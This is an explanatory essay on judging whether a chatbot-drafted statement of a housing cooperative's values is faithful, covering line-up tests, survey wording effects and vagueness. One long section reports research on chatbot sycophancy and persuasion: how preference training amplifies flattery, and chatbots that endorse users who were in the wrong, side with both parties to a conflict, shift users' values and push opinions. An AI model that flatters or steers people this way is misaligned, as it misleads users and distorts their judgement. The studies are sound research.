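If 90% of members agree with the original statement and 30% agree with its reverse, members favor the original. If 80% agree with the reverse, an applicant learns almost nothing from the original. The comparison also reveals acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content.

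The reverse of a statement has to be something a decent person could believe. Almost nobody would endorse "we are closed to new people", so a large gap between that and the original would show only that members prefer to sound pleasant. A suitable reverse is easier to write for values than for many other traits, because competing values, such as openness and tradition, can both be admirable.

Dickson and Kelly describe a similar control used with individuals, in which Greene and colleagues gave students their real personality profile and an inverted one. Final-year and graduate students could reliably pick out the real profile. Second-year students couldn't in one experiment but could in another, which suggests their ability was real but slight.

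People who agree with both versions aren't always being careless. In Yun and colleagues' study, one participant gave 6 out of 6 to both an answer based on his chats and its supposed opposite, explaining that they didn't contradict each other. Members of the cooperative may likewise want both openness and protection. If so, the secretary still has to ask which should come first.

### The line-up test

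Forer revealed the trick by reading out the first statement and asking who had something similar. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing. A line-up test lets members make this kind of comparison before they approve a statement. They are asked to pick out their own group's statement from a set that includes statements written for other groups.

Forer mentions earlier studies that asked judges to match personality descriptions to the right people. The results supported some readings by trained clinicians but not the claims of certain handwriting analysts. The psychologist Barry Beyerstein later proposed a similar test, in which clients of character readers try to find their own profile in an anonymous pile. Skepticality's *A Collection of Strange Beliefs, Amusing Deceptions, and Dangerous Delusions* presents this test as a guard against self-deception, but notes that it still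 relies on people's own judgement.

The cooperative could run the test as follows:

1. The secretary finds nine similar housing cooperatives and collects replies from their members.
2. The same chatbot, with the same instructions, writes a statement for each of the ten.
3. Someone removes names, places and other giveaways, and makes the statements about equally long.
4. Members read all ten in random order, and each picks the one they think describes their cooperative.
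5. The statement passes if more members pick it than any other.

Members have already read the existing paragraph, so the secretary would need a new draft.

If all ten statements are generic, they are interchangeable, and the cooperative's own will come first about once in ten tries. Suppose a faithful statement would come first seven times in ten. Then 70 of 100 faithful statements and 10 of 100 generic ones would pass. Since 70 of those 80 are faithful, a board that began with even odds could be about 88% confident that a statement that passed was faithful. In the earlier example, a successful approval vote raised the board's confidence only to about 55%.

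A failure is informative too. Of the 120 statements that fail, 30 are faithful, so the board's confidence would fall to 25%.

The one-in-ten figure comes from the design of the test, but the seven-in-ten figure is an assumption. The board could check that assumption by adding a statement carefully written by a few long-standing members and seeing whether the other members recognised it.

The starting odds also matter. Meehl gives the example of a test that detects 80% of brain-damaged patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has brain damage, most of the patients the test flags don't have it. Likewise, if only one in ten of the chatbot's statements is faithful, the board can be only 44% confident that a statement that passes the line-up is faithful. That is much higher than 10%, but the statement is still more likely to be generic.

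Members can also choose a statement because it is the most appealing of the ten. If 90 members all pick the best-written paragraph, their choices are not 90 independent pieces of evidence. The solution is to have members of all ten cooperatives take the same test. Guessing would lead about 10% of members to choose any given statement. If 40% of the cooperative's members choose its statement, but 35% of the members of the other cooperatives also choose it as theirs, then nearly all of its success comes from its general appeal.

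### What a line-up can't detect

A faithful statement may fail the test because the groups are alike. Forer points out that every vertebrate has two eyes, so having them doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another. If members of all ten cooperatives look after one another, a statement that says so is accurate, but nobody will be able to tell which cooperative it describes. Whether that matters depends on what the statement is for. An applicant choosing between buildings needs to know how they differ, but a board deciding whether to help a sick member needs to know only what its own members value.

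The more serious failure is when members accept a false statement as their own. Suppose the chatbot writes, "We are plain-spoken people who settle things face to face and never forget a debt." Everyone in the neighbourhood tells stories like this about the old dockworkers' building, so its members would pick the statement out at once. They would be correctly recognising the building's reputation, but the dockworkers retired years ago, and most of the residents are now nurses and teachers who settle things by email.

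Removing every mention of the docks wouldn't help, because the character traits themselves are the stereotype. A model may be especially prone to stereotyping a group that outsiders have written about a lot. A stereotyped statement might even do better in the line-up test, since a vivid stereotype is easier to recognise than an accurate account of what 90 people want. The test can show that a statement is recognisable as being about this group, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

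## How wording changes agreement

When members vote on a group statement, they are answering a one-question survey about whether they agree with it. Researchers have tested such questions since the 1940s and found that rewording one can move agreement by twenty percentage points, even when both wordings mean the same thing. Some of the cooperative's 81 favourable replies may therefore reflect how the chatbot phrased its paragraph.

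Most of the evidence comes from split-ballot experiments, in which researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give each group a different wording. Because the groups are random, a large difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the wording. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that a split ballot can show that wording matters without showing which wording measures opinion more accurately. Researchers can check someone's hourly pay against records, but no record exists of what that person really thinks about crime.

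### Agreeing regardless of content

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured acquiescence by asking some people whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime in America, and others whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame. In the first group 59.6% agreed, but in the second only 43.2% disagreed. The two figures would have been equal if wording made no difference. A newspaper could have used the experiment to report either that most Americans blame individuals more or that only a minority do.

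In a related 1974 experiment, the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, replaced an agree-or-disagree item about women in politics with a choice between two views. This changed people's answers, and *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that the effect generally appeared again in 1982.

The strength of acquiescence depends heavily on who answers. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) reanalysed a 2020 online experiment that used true-or-false claims about an American election. For example, some people saw "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and others saw that he did not. The gap between the two wordings averaged 14.7 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2025, the gap was 11.7 points on the same survey platform but only 4.9 on a higher-quality one. The original data had suggested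 that people with postgraduate degrees were the most prone to acquiescence. That pattern, which the researchers attribute to careless and dishonest respondents, disappeared on the better platform.

The cooperative's members have more reason to read carefully than strangers filling in online surveys. But they know the secretary, and may find it awkward to vote against a neighbour's friendly paragraph. Their acquiescence could be weaker or stronger than in either of these samples, so the board would have to measure it.

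### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1941, Donald Rugg reported that 75% of people said no when asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, but only 54% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Forbidding a speech is the same as not allowing it, but many people who would refuse to allow these speeches would not forbid them.

This finding has held up well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people. According to Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Rugg's effect appeared in 36 replications across ten countries and seven languages.

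One explanation is that "forbid" sounds more extreme, so people want stronger reasons before they agree to forbid something. The word may also affect how they think about the issue. In three experiments with 655 people, *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* found that reading arguments for and against something changed people's attitudes more when the question was about forbidding it than about allowing it. A cooperative might therefore discuss subletting differently, and vote differently, if the question is whether to "forbid" it rather than whether to "allow" it.

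Adding a word that people cherish can also raise agreement. In 1974, Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether someone should be allowed to make a speech against churches and religion, and 65.8% said yes. When they asked whether the person should be allowed "the freedom" to speak, 71.7% said yes. Silber and colleagues repeated this with 23,370 people in 11 countries. The extra words raised support in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States, where the increase was 2.8 points. They made no significant difference in the other six countries, which included France and the United Kingdom. The effect was larger where people valued freedom more.

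These shifts are small, partly because between 79% and 94% of people already supported the speech. But they suggest how a statement could win support by using a group's favourite words. "We will repair the courtyard as the founders would have wished" might appeal to the cooperative's older members, who love the founders' supper, without persuading anyone that the courtyard needs repairing.

Wording doesn't always change agreement. Doherty, Garbarski and Guzman Rivera (2023), in *Null Effects of Framing Welcoming Ordinances*, gave residents of Cook County, Illinois, different accounts of the purpose of a local immigration policy. Attitudes to the policy didn't change, overall or within any subgroup they examined. A board therefore can't assume that its wording has inflated approval, or use a figure from someone else's survey to correct for it.

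### Opinions that people don't have

People also give opinions on matters they know nothing about. Kalton and Schuman describe two experiments on proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of. About 30% of people gave an opinion, but 10% or fewer did when the question offered "no opinion" as an answer. George Bishop and colleagues asked about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third of the people they interviewed were for or against it.

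The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that many survey answers express "non-attitudes". He compared the same Americans' answers to the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On one question, about leaving housing and electric power to private business, the answers changed as if a small group held firm views and everyone else answered at random. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that people with steady opinions will also give unsteady answers if a question is vague. Approval of a vague group statement may therefore mean little, even if members do have opinions.

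The number of members who agree with a statement can stay the same even when many members change their answers. Suppose 80 members of a cooperative vote on whether tradition should come before new ideas, and 60 agree in both March and April. Between the two votes, 15 of the 60 who agreed may have switched to disagreeing, and 15 of the 20 who disagreed may have switched to agreeing. Three-quarters of each group would then agree in April, so a member's March answer wouldn't help predict their April answer. The cooperative can detect this only by asking twice and comparing each member's two answers.

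Offering "I haven't thought about this" as an answer is easier. Kalton and Schuman report that when interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, the share with no opinion typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points, while the balance of opinion among the rest usually stayed about the same. If 18 of the cooperative's 90 members chose that answer and nine-tenths of the others still endorsed the paragraph, it would have about 65 supporters instead of 81. That is still a large majority, but the board would know that a fifth of the members had no view for it to report. Some might form a view while answering, as people often do with values, so it would be worth asking them again after a discussion.

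### Principles and cases

The most important fault for statements of values is that people agree on principles but disagree about what follows from them. For *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (1960), Prothro and Grigg interviewed registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7% and 98.0% of them agreed with each abstract principle, for example that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy and that minorities should be free to criticise majority decisions.

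The researchers then asked about ten applications of these principles, such as whether a Communist should be allowed to make a speech in the city, or whether only taxpayers should vote on tax-funded projects. None of the applications reached 90% agreement or 90% disagreement. On more than half, opinion was closer to an even split than to unanimity. Education made people's answers more consistent with the principles, but even among the highly educated, 76% in Ann Arbor and 82% in Tallahassee wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-funded projects, which contradicts the principle of equal influence.

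Gallup found an even steeper drop in 1938, when 96% of Americans said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 40% would let radicals hold meetings and express their views, and 36% would let communists do so. In June 2024, Mchangama and Geer put questions from a 1939 poll to 1,000 Americans and got much the same result as the original poll. The vast majority agreed that democracy requires freedom of speech, but only about half thought that anybody should be allowed to speak on any subject at any time.

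People who support free speech in the abstract but would silence a Communist aren't necessarily hypocrites. Prothro and Grigg suggest that they are expressing their feelings about communism, not about speech. A concrete case brings in a second value, and people have to decide which matters more to them. So many people can agree on the abstract question because it doesn't require that decision.

### Writing for agreement

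Someone who wants members to approve a statement can exploit all of this. A chatbot asked for something short and warm may produce the same result without anyone intending it.

The simplest way to win agreement is to use a vague noun that most people like. In 2025 the polling company YouGov gave 2,452 people a list of topics and asked whether they supported or opposed "a ban on each of the following". Democrats generally favour diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives, yet 60% of them said they supported banning these. When YouGov moved the word "ban" from the heading into each line of the list, 86% of Democrats opposed the ban. Bolding and underlining the word in the heading had made no significant difference. Many people had apparently seen the name of something they liked and ticked "support". Lists encourage skimming, so community members would probably read a single paragraph more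 carefully, but "home" and "new ideas" may still win approval for whatever sentence they appear in.

A writer can also change agreement by putting several claims in one sentence. Suppose 85% of members accept each of three claims, and the ballot combines them. If members agree only when they accept all three, support could range from 55%, if different people doubt each claim, to 85%, if the same people doubt all three. If members agree when they accept most of the sentence, support could be close to 100%. The total doesn't show which claims members accept.

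A writer can also leave out the cost, which lets each member imagine one they can afford. Even when the cost is included, how the writer presents true information about it can change people's answers. Greenberg and Harris (2022), in *Our research shows how word choice can have a huge impact on survey results*, asked mostly conservative Americans about military spending. Of those who first read its share of *all* federal spending, 62% said the country was spending too little. Of those who read its share of *discretionary* spending, a smaller total that makes the military's share look larger, only 26.5% said so.

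Finally, a writer can avoid naming an alternative. According to Kalton and Schuman, changing "Do you favour this?" to "Do you favour or oppose this?" generally makes only a small difference, whereas spelling out a real alternative often makes a large one. They also describe an experiment on what people value in a job. When people chose from a list of five items, 59.1% picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. When they answered in their own words, only 21.3% mentioned anything similar, and nearly 60% gave an answer that wasn't on the list. A group statement offers people only one item, so those who agree with it may not have named it themselves.

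Asking about a claim without giving an alternative can even create support for it. *Do survey questions spread conspiracy beliefs* found that people who answered a standard question about a conspiracy theory became more likely to endorse it later. A question that made people choose between the conspiracy and an ordinary explanation did not have this effect. An approval vote might likewise make members more attached to a statement.

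All four devices appear in the cooperative's statement:

| Words in the statement | Why they are easy to accept | A harder question on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| "a home is more than four walls" | No opposing option, since nobody thinks a home is only four walls | Should the empty shop downstairs become a common room or another flat? |
| "look after one another, respect our differences and make our decisions together" | Three claims with one answer | May the board spend a month's rent without a vote? |
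| "honour what earlier members built" | No cost | Would you pay 2% more rent to restore the original staircase? |
| "open to new people and new ideas" | Vague nouns, since "new people" could mean strangers or members' grown-up children | Should an outsider who has waited longer get a flat before a member's cousin? |

Eighty-one members could endorse every line of the statement and still split about evenly on all four questions in the right-hand column, though none of this makes the statement false.

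### Splitting the ballot

The opposite-statement control, in which half the members rate each version, also lets the board correct for acquiescence, but only if accepting one version means rejecting the other. Members may want both openness and protection, so the statement should rank them: "When they conflict, openness to new people should come before protecting the community we have." The secretary can reverse it by swapping the two values.

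Suppose 40 members in each half reply, and each has to agree or disagree. Of those who see the statement, 32 agree, or 80%. Of those who see its opposite, 18 agree, or 45%. The other 22 disagree with the opposite, so 55% of that half favour putting openness first. The balanced estimate of support is the average of the two figures:

(80 + 55) / 2 = 67.5%

The calculation assumes that acquiescence adds the same amount to agreement with both versions. If true support is *s* and the added amount is *a*, the share of members who agree with the statement is *s* + *a*, and the share who disagree with its opposite is *s* − *a*. The average of the two figures is *s*, and half the difference between them is *a*, the size of the bias, which here is 12.5 points. The same method, applied to Schuman and Presser's question about crime, gives an estimate of 51.4% for the share of Americans who blamed individuals.

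The same figures would fit a cooperative in which a quarter of the members agree with any statement. Among the remaining three-quarters, about 73% would favour openness. The balanced estimate is lower because it counts the members who agree with any statement as evenly divided. This is a reasonable convention, but those members' answers don't show what they think about openness.

The estimate will be wrong if one version puts members off more than the other attracts them, as happens with "forbid" and "not allow". With so few replies, it also depends on which members happened to see which version, and chance could move it by up to ten points in either direction. The board should read 67.5% as "probably a majority, but well short of 80%".

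A small group may prefer to print both versions on every ballot and ask members to choose between them. Cruz and colleagues recommend this format over asking whether people agree with a single claim, and it means every member answers the same question. The secretary should vary which version comes first, since the first option on a written list sometimes has a slight advantage.

### What a statement rules out

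Balancing the ballot doesn't help with a statement that everyone accepts because it commits them to nothing. The board also needs to consider the statement's specificity, or how much it rules out. The philosopher Karl Popper similarly held that the more a scientific theory rules out, the more information it gives about the world. The test for a group statement is which of the group's possible decisions would conflict with it.

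Suppose a flat in the cooperative becomes free, and the five households on the waiting list have waited nine, seven, five, three and one years. The board could choose any of them. The votes below are invented, but the number of households each statement rules out follows from its wording.

| Statement | Households ruled out | Members who approve, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| We value fairness. | 0 | 88 |
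| We value fairness, so nobody may overtake a household that has waited five years longer. | 2 | 71 |
| We value fairness, so the household that has waited longest gets the flat. | 4 | 49 |

"We value fairness" rules out none of the five choices, because someone could defend each of them as fair. One member thinks fairness means waiting your turn, another thinks it means helping the family with the greatest need, and a third thinks it means rewarding years of work on the building. All three can approve of the sentence, but once it becomes a rule about who waits longer, at least two of them have a reason to vote against it.

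Among consistent voters, approval can only stay the same or fall as statements become more specific in this way. Anyone who thinks the household that has waited longest should always come first must also think that nobody should overtake a household that has waited five years longer. But some people would accept the milder rule and not the stricter one. Selecting statements for approval therefore favours vague ones.

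Mentioning the rule's downside could lower approval further without changing the rule. The household that has waited nine years could be a single man with a decent flat elsewhere, and the one that has waited a year could be a couple with a baby in one damp room. Some of the 49 supporters may change their minds when they read that the couple will have to wait, because they hadn't pictured such a case when they approved the rule.

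Approval figures are therefore comparable only between statements that rule out about the same amount. Support from 49 of 90 members for a rule that settles who gets the flat is more useful to the board than support from 88 for a sentence that doesn't decide any dispute. The board could ask the chatbot for five realistic disputes and check how many each draft would decide, which would take a few minutes and wouldn't require a vote.

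### When vagueness is honest

Specific wording can make agreement harder. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that societies often depend on what he called incompletely theorized agreements, in which people agree on something without agreeing on all the reasons for it or all its consequences. The drafters of a constitution can agree to guarantee freedom of speech or equality because they leave later generations to work out what these require. If they had to settle every application first, they might never agree on a constitution.

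On this view, "we value fairness" may be accurate. The members agree that the board should be able to justify its choice of household on grounds other than favouritism, but they haven't agreed on which grounds. A more specific sentence would get more attention from applicants, but it would attribute to the cooperative a view it doesn't have.

Prothro and Grigg's results give this argument some support. The United States was a functioning democracy even though voters disagreed about most applications of its principles. They suggest that habit and a willingness to follow set procedures matter more than agreement on specifics. In Tallahassee, 42% of those interviewed said a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a Black candidate had campaigned a few months earlier, and white residents had not tried to obstruct the campaign. Answers about concrete cases can thus fail to predict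 what people will do, just as answers about principles can.

Sunstein was at least as interested in the reverse kind of agreement, where people settle a case and leave the principle open. One person may want to protect an endangered species because it might yield a medicine, and another because of a duty to nature, but they can vote for the same law. Similarly, members of the cooperative who disagree about what fairness means might all think that the couple with the baby should get this flat. A statement that listed a few such decisions would be specific without requiring a shared theory.

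Sunstein's argument has a weakness when it is used to defend a vague statement, because someone soon has to answer the question the statement leaves open. Somebody has to allocate the next flat, and a vague principle leaves the choice to whoever that is. "We stay open to new people" would not have stopped the cooperative's board from favouring members' relatives. Courts and legislatures argue publicly about what a constitution's vague words mean, but most associations have no similar process unless they set one up.

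Vague wording also misleads readers who take it for a decision. An applicant who reads "we value fairness" may reasonably expect the cooperative to have a rule about waiting. The secretary can prevent this by stating what remains undecided: "We agree that flats should go to people fairly. We have not agreed whether that means the longest wait or the greatest need, so the board will publish its reasons each time." Members who approve this wording know what they are leaving to the board, and applicants know what to ask.

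## Flattery and persuasion

A warmly written paragraph about a community's values can win members' approval by flattering them or by persuading them, and an approval rating combines both effects. Flattered members call a sentence accurate because they like it, even though it is still false. Persuasion changes what members value, so a sentence that was false when the chatbot wrote it may be true by the time they vote.

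Suppose the cooperative's statement had said "We put newcomers' needs before our relatives' claims", and 81 of the 90 members approved. If the secretary had asked everyone privately about that priority both before and after they read the text, the 81 might have divided like this:

| Put newcomers first before reading | Put newcomers first after reading | Members | Likely reason for approving |
|---|---|---|---|
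| Yes | Yes | 36 | The sentence reports their view |
| No | Yes | 27 | The text persuaded them |
| No | No | 18 | Flattery, politeness or haste |

If none of the other nine members ever put newcomers first, the sentence described 40% of the cooperative before the members read it and 70% afterwards. The 90% approval rate matches neither figure.

### How training rewards pleasing answers

Researchers call flattery by language models sycophancy. Part of the cause is the stage of training in which developers use people's judgments to adjust a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this stage mathematically. In outline, it works like this:

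1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. The gap between two scores reflects how often people prefer one answer to the other.
3. Developers adjust the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

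If people slightly prefer pleasing answers, the second step turns that preference into a higher score, and the third makes such answers more common. Suppose the model has only two answers to choose from, one pleasing and one accurate, and people pick the pleasing one 60% of the time. In the usual formula for the reward model, the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In an idealised version of the third step,

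odds of the pleasing answer after training = odds before × *e*^(*β* × gap)

where *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Here each unit of *β* multiplies the odds by 1.5. A model that began by giving each answer half the time would give the pleasing one 60% of the time if *β* is 1, 69% if it is 2, and 88% if it is 5. A mild preference among the raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model.

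Human ratings favour flattery only some of the time. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored all the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. It is uncertain how far this applies to statements of values, because it is harder to tell when a flattering remark about a community is false.

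Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers. Nobody has tested this, but the cooperative's members are in the same position when they vote, since they send in replies about themselves and then judge a text made from those replies.

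Users can also invite flattery by accident. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked a chatbot for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without saying that the user really liked the piece. Excluding ties, the feedback was more positive 95% of the time when the remark was included. Instructing the chatbot to put accuracy first lowered this to 65%. A chair who pastes in the draft and writes "I love this, what do you think?" will learn little from the reply.

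### What flattering chatbots do to people

The best-known experiments concern personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

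The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts. Across the three experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

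Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore show how the effects of flattery and disapproval differ, but not how far flattery moves people from what they would have thought on their own.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included other comparisons, in three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), participants in the first experiment discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their views, or one told to question them. A control group talked with a chatbot about cats and dogs.

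Short conversations with validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. Validating chatbots also made people rate their own intelligence and empathy higher relative to the average person's. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, so a board can't detect flattery by asking members whether a text seems balanced.

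To separate the two faults, the third experiment had some chatbots give facts on one side of the issue and others only validate or disagree. The one-sided facts were the main reason people's attitudes changed, and validation was the main reason they enjoyed the chats. If group statements work the same way, a line such as "we look after one another" will mostly win approval without changing anyone's mind, while a page of selected facts about how well newcomers have settled in is more likely to persuade people.

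A larger experiment gives reason to doubt that flattery usually distorts decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks drawn from a set of 30, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot flattered them and gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to the chatbot than if they had not. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive them apart.

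Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery, and accuracy improved on tasks with correct answers. A version told to flatter more did less to bring people's views together. Participants also found that version less useful and less enjoyable, so people don't want unlimited flattery.

These results conflict less with those of Cheng and colleagues than they seem to. One experiment compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, and the other compared it with no chatbot. Both sets of results could be right, since a flattering chatbot can be worse than a disapproving one but better than none.

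Naveed and Fain found a similar limit to the appeal of flattery. They had 200 people each discuss policy with one of four chatbots. One was an ordinary chatbot, one was told to put accuracy first, and two were told to flatter. In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each chatbot to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first chatbot ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, and the most flattering one 9%.

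People nevertheless trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one (3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.3) and found it less respectful and less satisfying. The flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable. The instructions changed the chatbots' tone as well as their frankness, so people may have disliked the tone rather than the disagreement. People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions. Members' approval of a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to whether it has persuaded them.

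### Flattering a group

All these experiments flattered individuals, but people are also attached to their groups. According to social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. In 1992 Riia Luhtanen and Jennifer Crocker published a questionnaire to measure this collective self-esteem, partly through questions about how good people think their groups are and how they think others see those groups. A statement on the cooperative's website affects both, so members have a personal reason to want it to be favourable.

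People also describe their own groups favourably without lying. In 1989 Anne Maass and colleagues studied members of rival neighbourhood teams in Ferrara, an Italian town with an annual horse race. Participants saw cartoons of people from their own or a rival team behaving well or badly, and chose among descriptions of each scene. They tended to describe good behaviour by their own side in abstract terms, which suggest a lasting trait, and bad behaviour in concrete terms, which suggest a single event. They did the reverse for rivals.

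The cooperative's members might likewise write "we're a caring building" about a neighbour who brought soup, but "a flat went to someone's cousin in March" about the lettings. A chatbot looking for general themes in these replies would probably keep the first comment and drop the second as a detail. Its statement would then flatter the cooperative even if the chatbot added no praise.

Groups also contain opposing sides, and a chatbot can flatter both. Naveed and Fain tested chatbots on 1,591 conflicts, each described once from each side. The ordinary chatbot told both parties that they weren't in the wrong in 25% of the conflicts, and the most flattering version did so in 63%. Members who want to sublet and neighbours who object could both come to the annual meeting with a chatbot's support.

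Some groups may choose a chatbot because it shares their outlook. Dennis Petri, who directs an institute for religious freedom, says in Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions* that he declined an invitation to help train a chatbot to give conservative answers. He says people need tools that help them find out when they are wrong. If a congregation asked a chatbot tuned to its own beliefs to describe the congregation, the answer would be unlikely to show members where they are wrong.

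### Whether members reject unwelcome truths

No well-known experiment has given real communities accurate statements about themselves and varied only how flattering they were. The nearest evidence concerns criticism of nations. In a 2002 study by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues, Australians reacted less defensively to criticism of Australia when it was attributed to a fellow Australian rather than an outsider. In a later study by Hornsey and Armin Imani, outsiders who had lived in Australia provoked no less defensiveness than outsiders who hadn't. People seemed to care more about whether the critic meant well than how much the critic knew.

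Members may therefore reject a true sentence because of who appears to have written it. It isn't clear whether they would treat a chatbot as an outsider. In *For Me or Against Me*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and accepted it more readily, when it came from AI rather than a person. Those decisions were about individuals, and a member may feel differently about AI criticism of the whole building.

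A study of Dutch students by Bertjan Doosje and colleagues (1998) suggests that mixing praise with criticism has its own risk. When the students read an account of the Netherlands' colonial past that included both good and bad conduct, those who identified strongly with their country felt less guilt than those who identified weakly, perhaps because the good conduct gave them a way to excuse the bad. In the cooperative, the members most attached to the building might read "we welcome strangers, though relatives got eight of the last ten flats" and remember only that they welcome strangers.

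This evidence suggests that some members would probably reject an accurate but unflattering statement, especially from an outsider. It doesn't show how many would, and criticism of a nation may be easier to dismiss than a list of who got which flat.

### Values that shift after a conversation

A chatbot can also change what people say they value without flattering them or arguing for anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner wanted to stay. Participants filled in part of Schwartz's values questionnaire after each dilemma.

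For the second dilemma only, three-quarters of the participants spent up to ten minutes discussing it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything, and did not name any values in the instructions. The remaining participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The researchers compared the weight people gave to personal goals, such as achievement and independence, with the weight given to social goals, such as tradition and care for others. People who had a conversation shifted towards personal goals by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a small to medium effect) relative to those who only read a summary. Most of the shift came from greater emphasis on self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement.

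The shift was large enough to reverse people's average priorities, from social goals first before the conversation to personal goals first straight afterwards. A group that surveyed its members at that moment could publish a statement with its priorities in the wrong order.

By the third dilemma, which people tackled without AI, the difference from the comparison group had almost disappeared. The typical session lasted only 29 minutes, so the shift faded quickly. It probably reflected which values people had in mind while answering rather than a lasting change in what they cared about. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the summary, which may account for some of the difference. People's ratings of the chatbot did not predict how far they shifted.

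Deliberate attempts to change people's views can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to shift people's moral judgments had an effect that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had none. They also cite a 30-minute exercise without AI that still had a detectable effect on people's values four weeks later.

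If the cooperative uses a chatbot to interview members about their values, it should give them the questionnaire before the interview or on a later day.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Members might also use a chatbot to help write their replies to the secretary. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied an early version of this problem by asking 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggested continuations from a model that the researchers had set to favour one side.

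People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone, although they wrote most of their sentences without accepting any of its suggestions. The assistant also affected people's answers to a later survey, in which 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Only 10% of people noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant agreed with their own views, compared with 30% when it disagreed.

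Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found a similar shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2024). Warnings about the assistant's bias, given before or after the writing, didn't reduce the shift. Interactive suggestions had more influence than similar ones in static text, according to the abstract of the published version, which appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*.

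*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people writing with an opinionated assistant move from recalling their own ideas to judging and developing the assistant's. A member who would have written about the broken lift may instead spend the time improving a suggested sentence about community spirit. The secretary could ask members to write down their main points before they open a chatbot.

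Chatbots have a larger effect when someone sets them up to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 participants and more than 700 political issues. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. More than a third of the immediate effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a study of 8,000 people that also found sizeable effects on behaviour, such as signing a petition.

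A short paragraph on a website is much less persuasive than any of these conversations. The risk of persuasion is greater when a chatbot has interviewed the members, helped them write their replies, and answered their objections to the draft.

### Leaders persuade too

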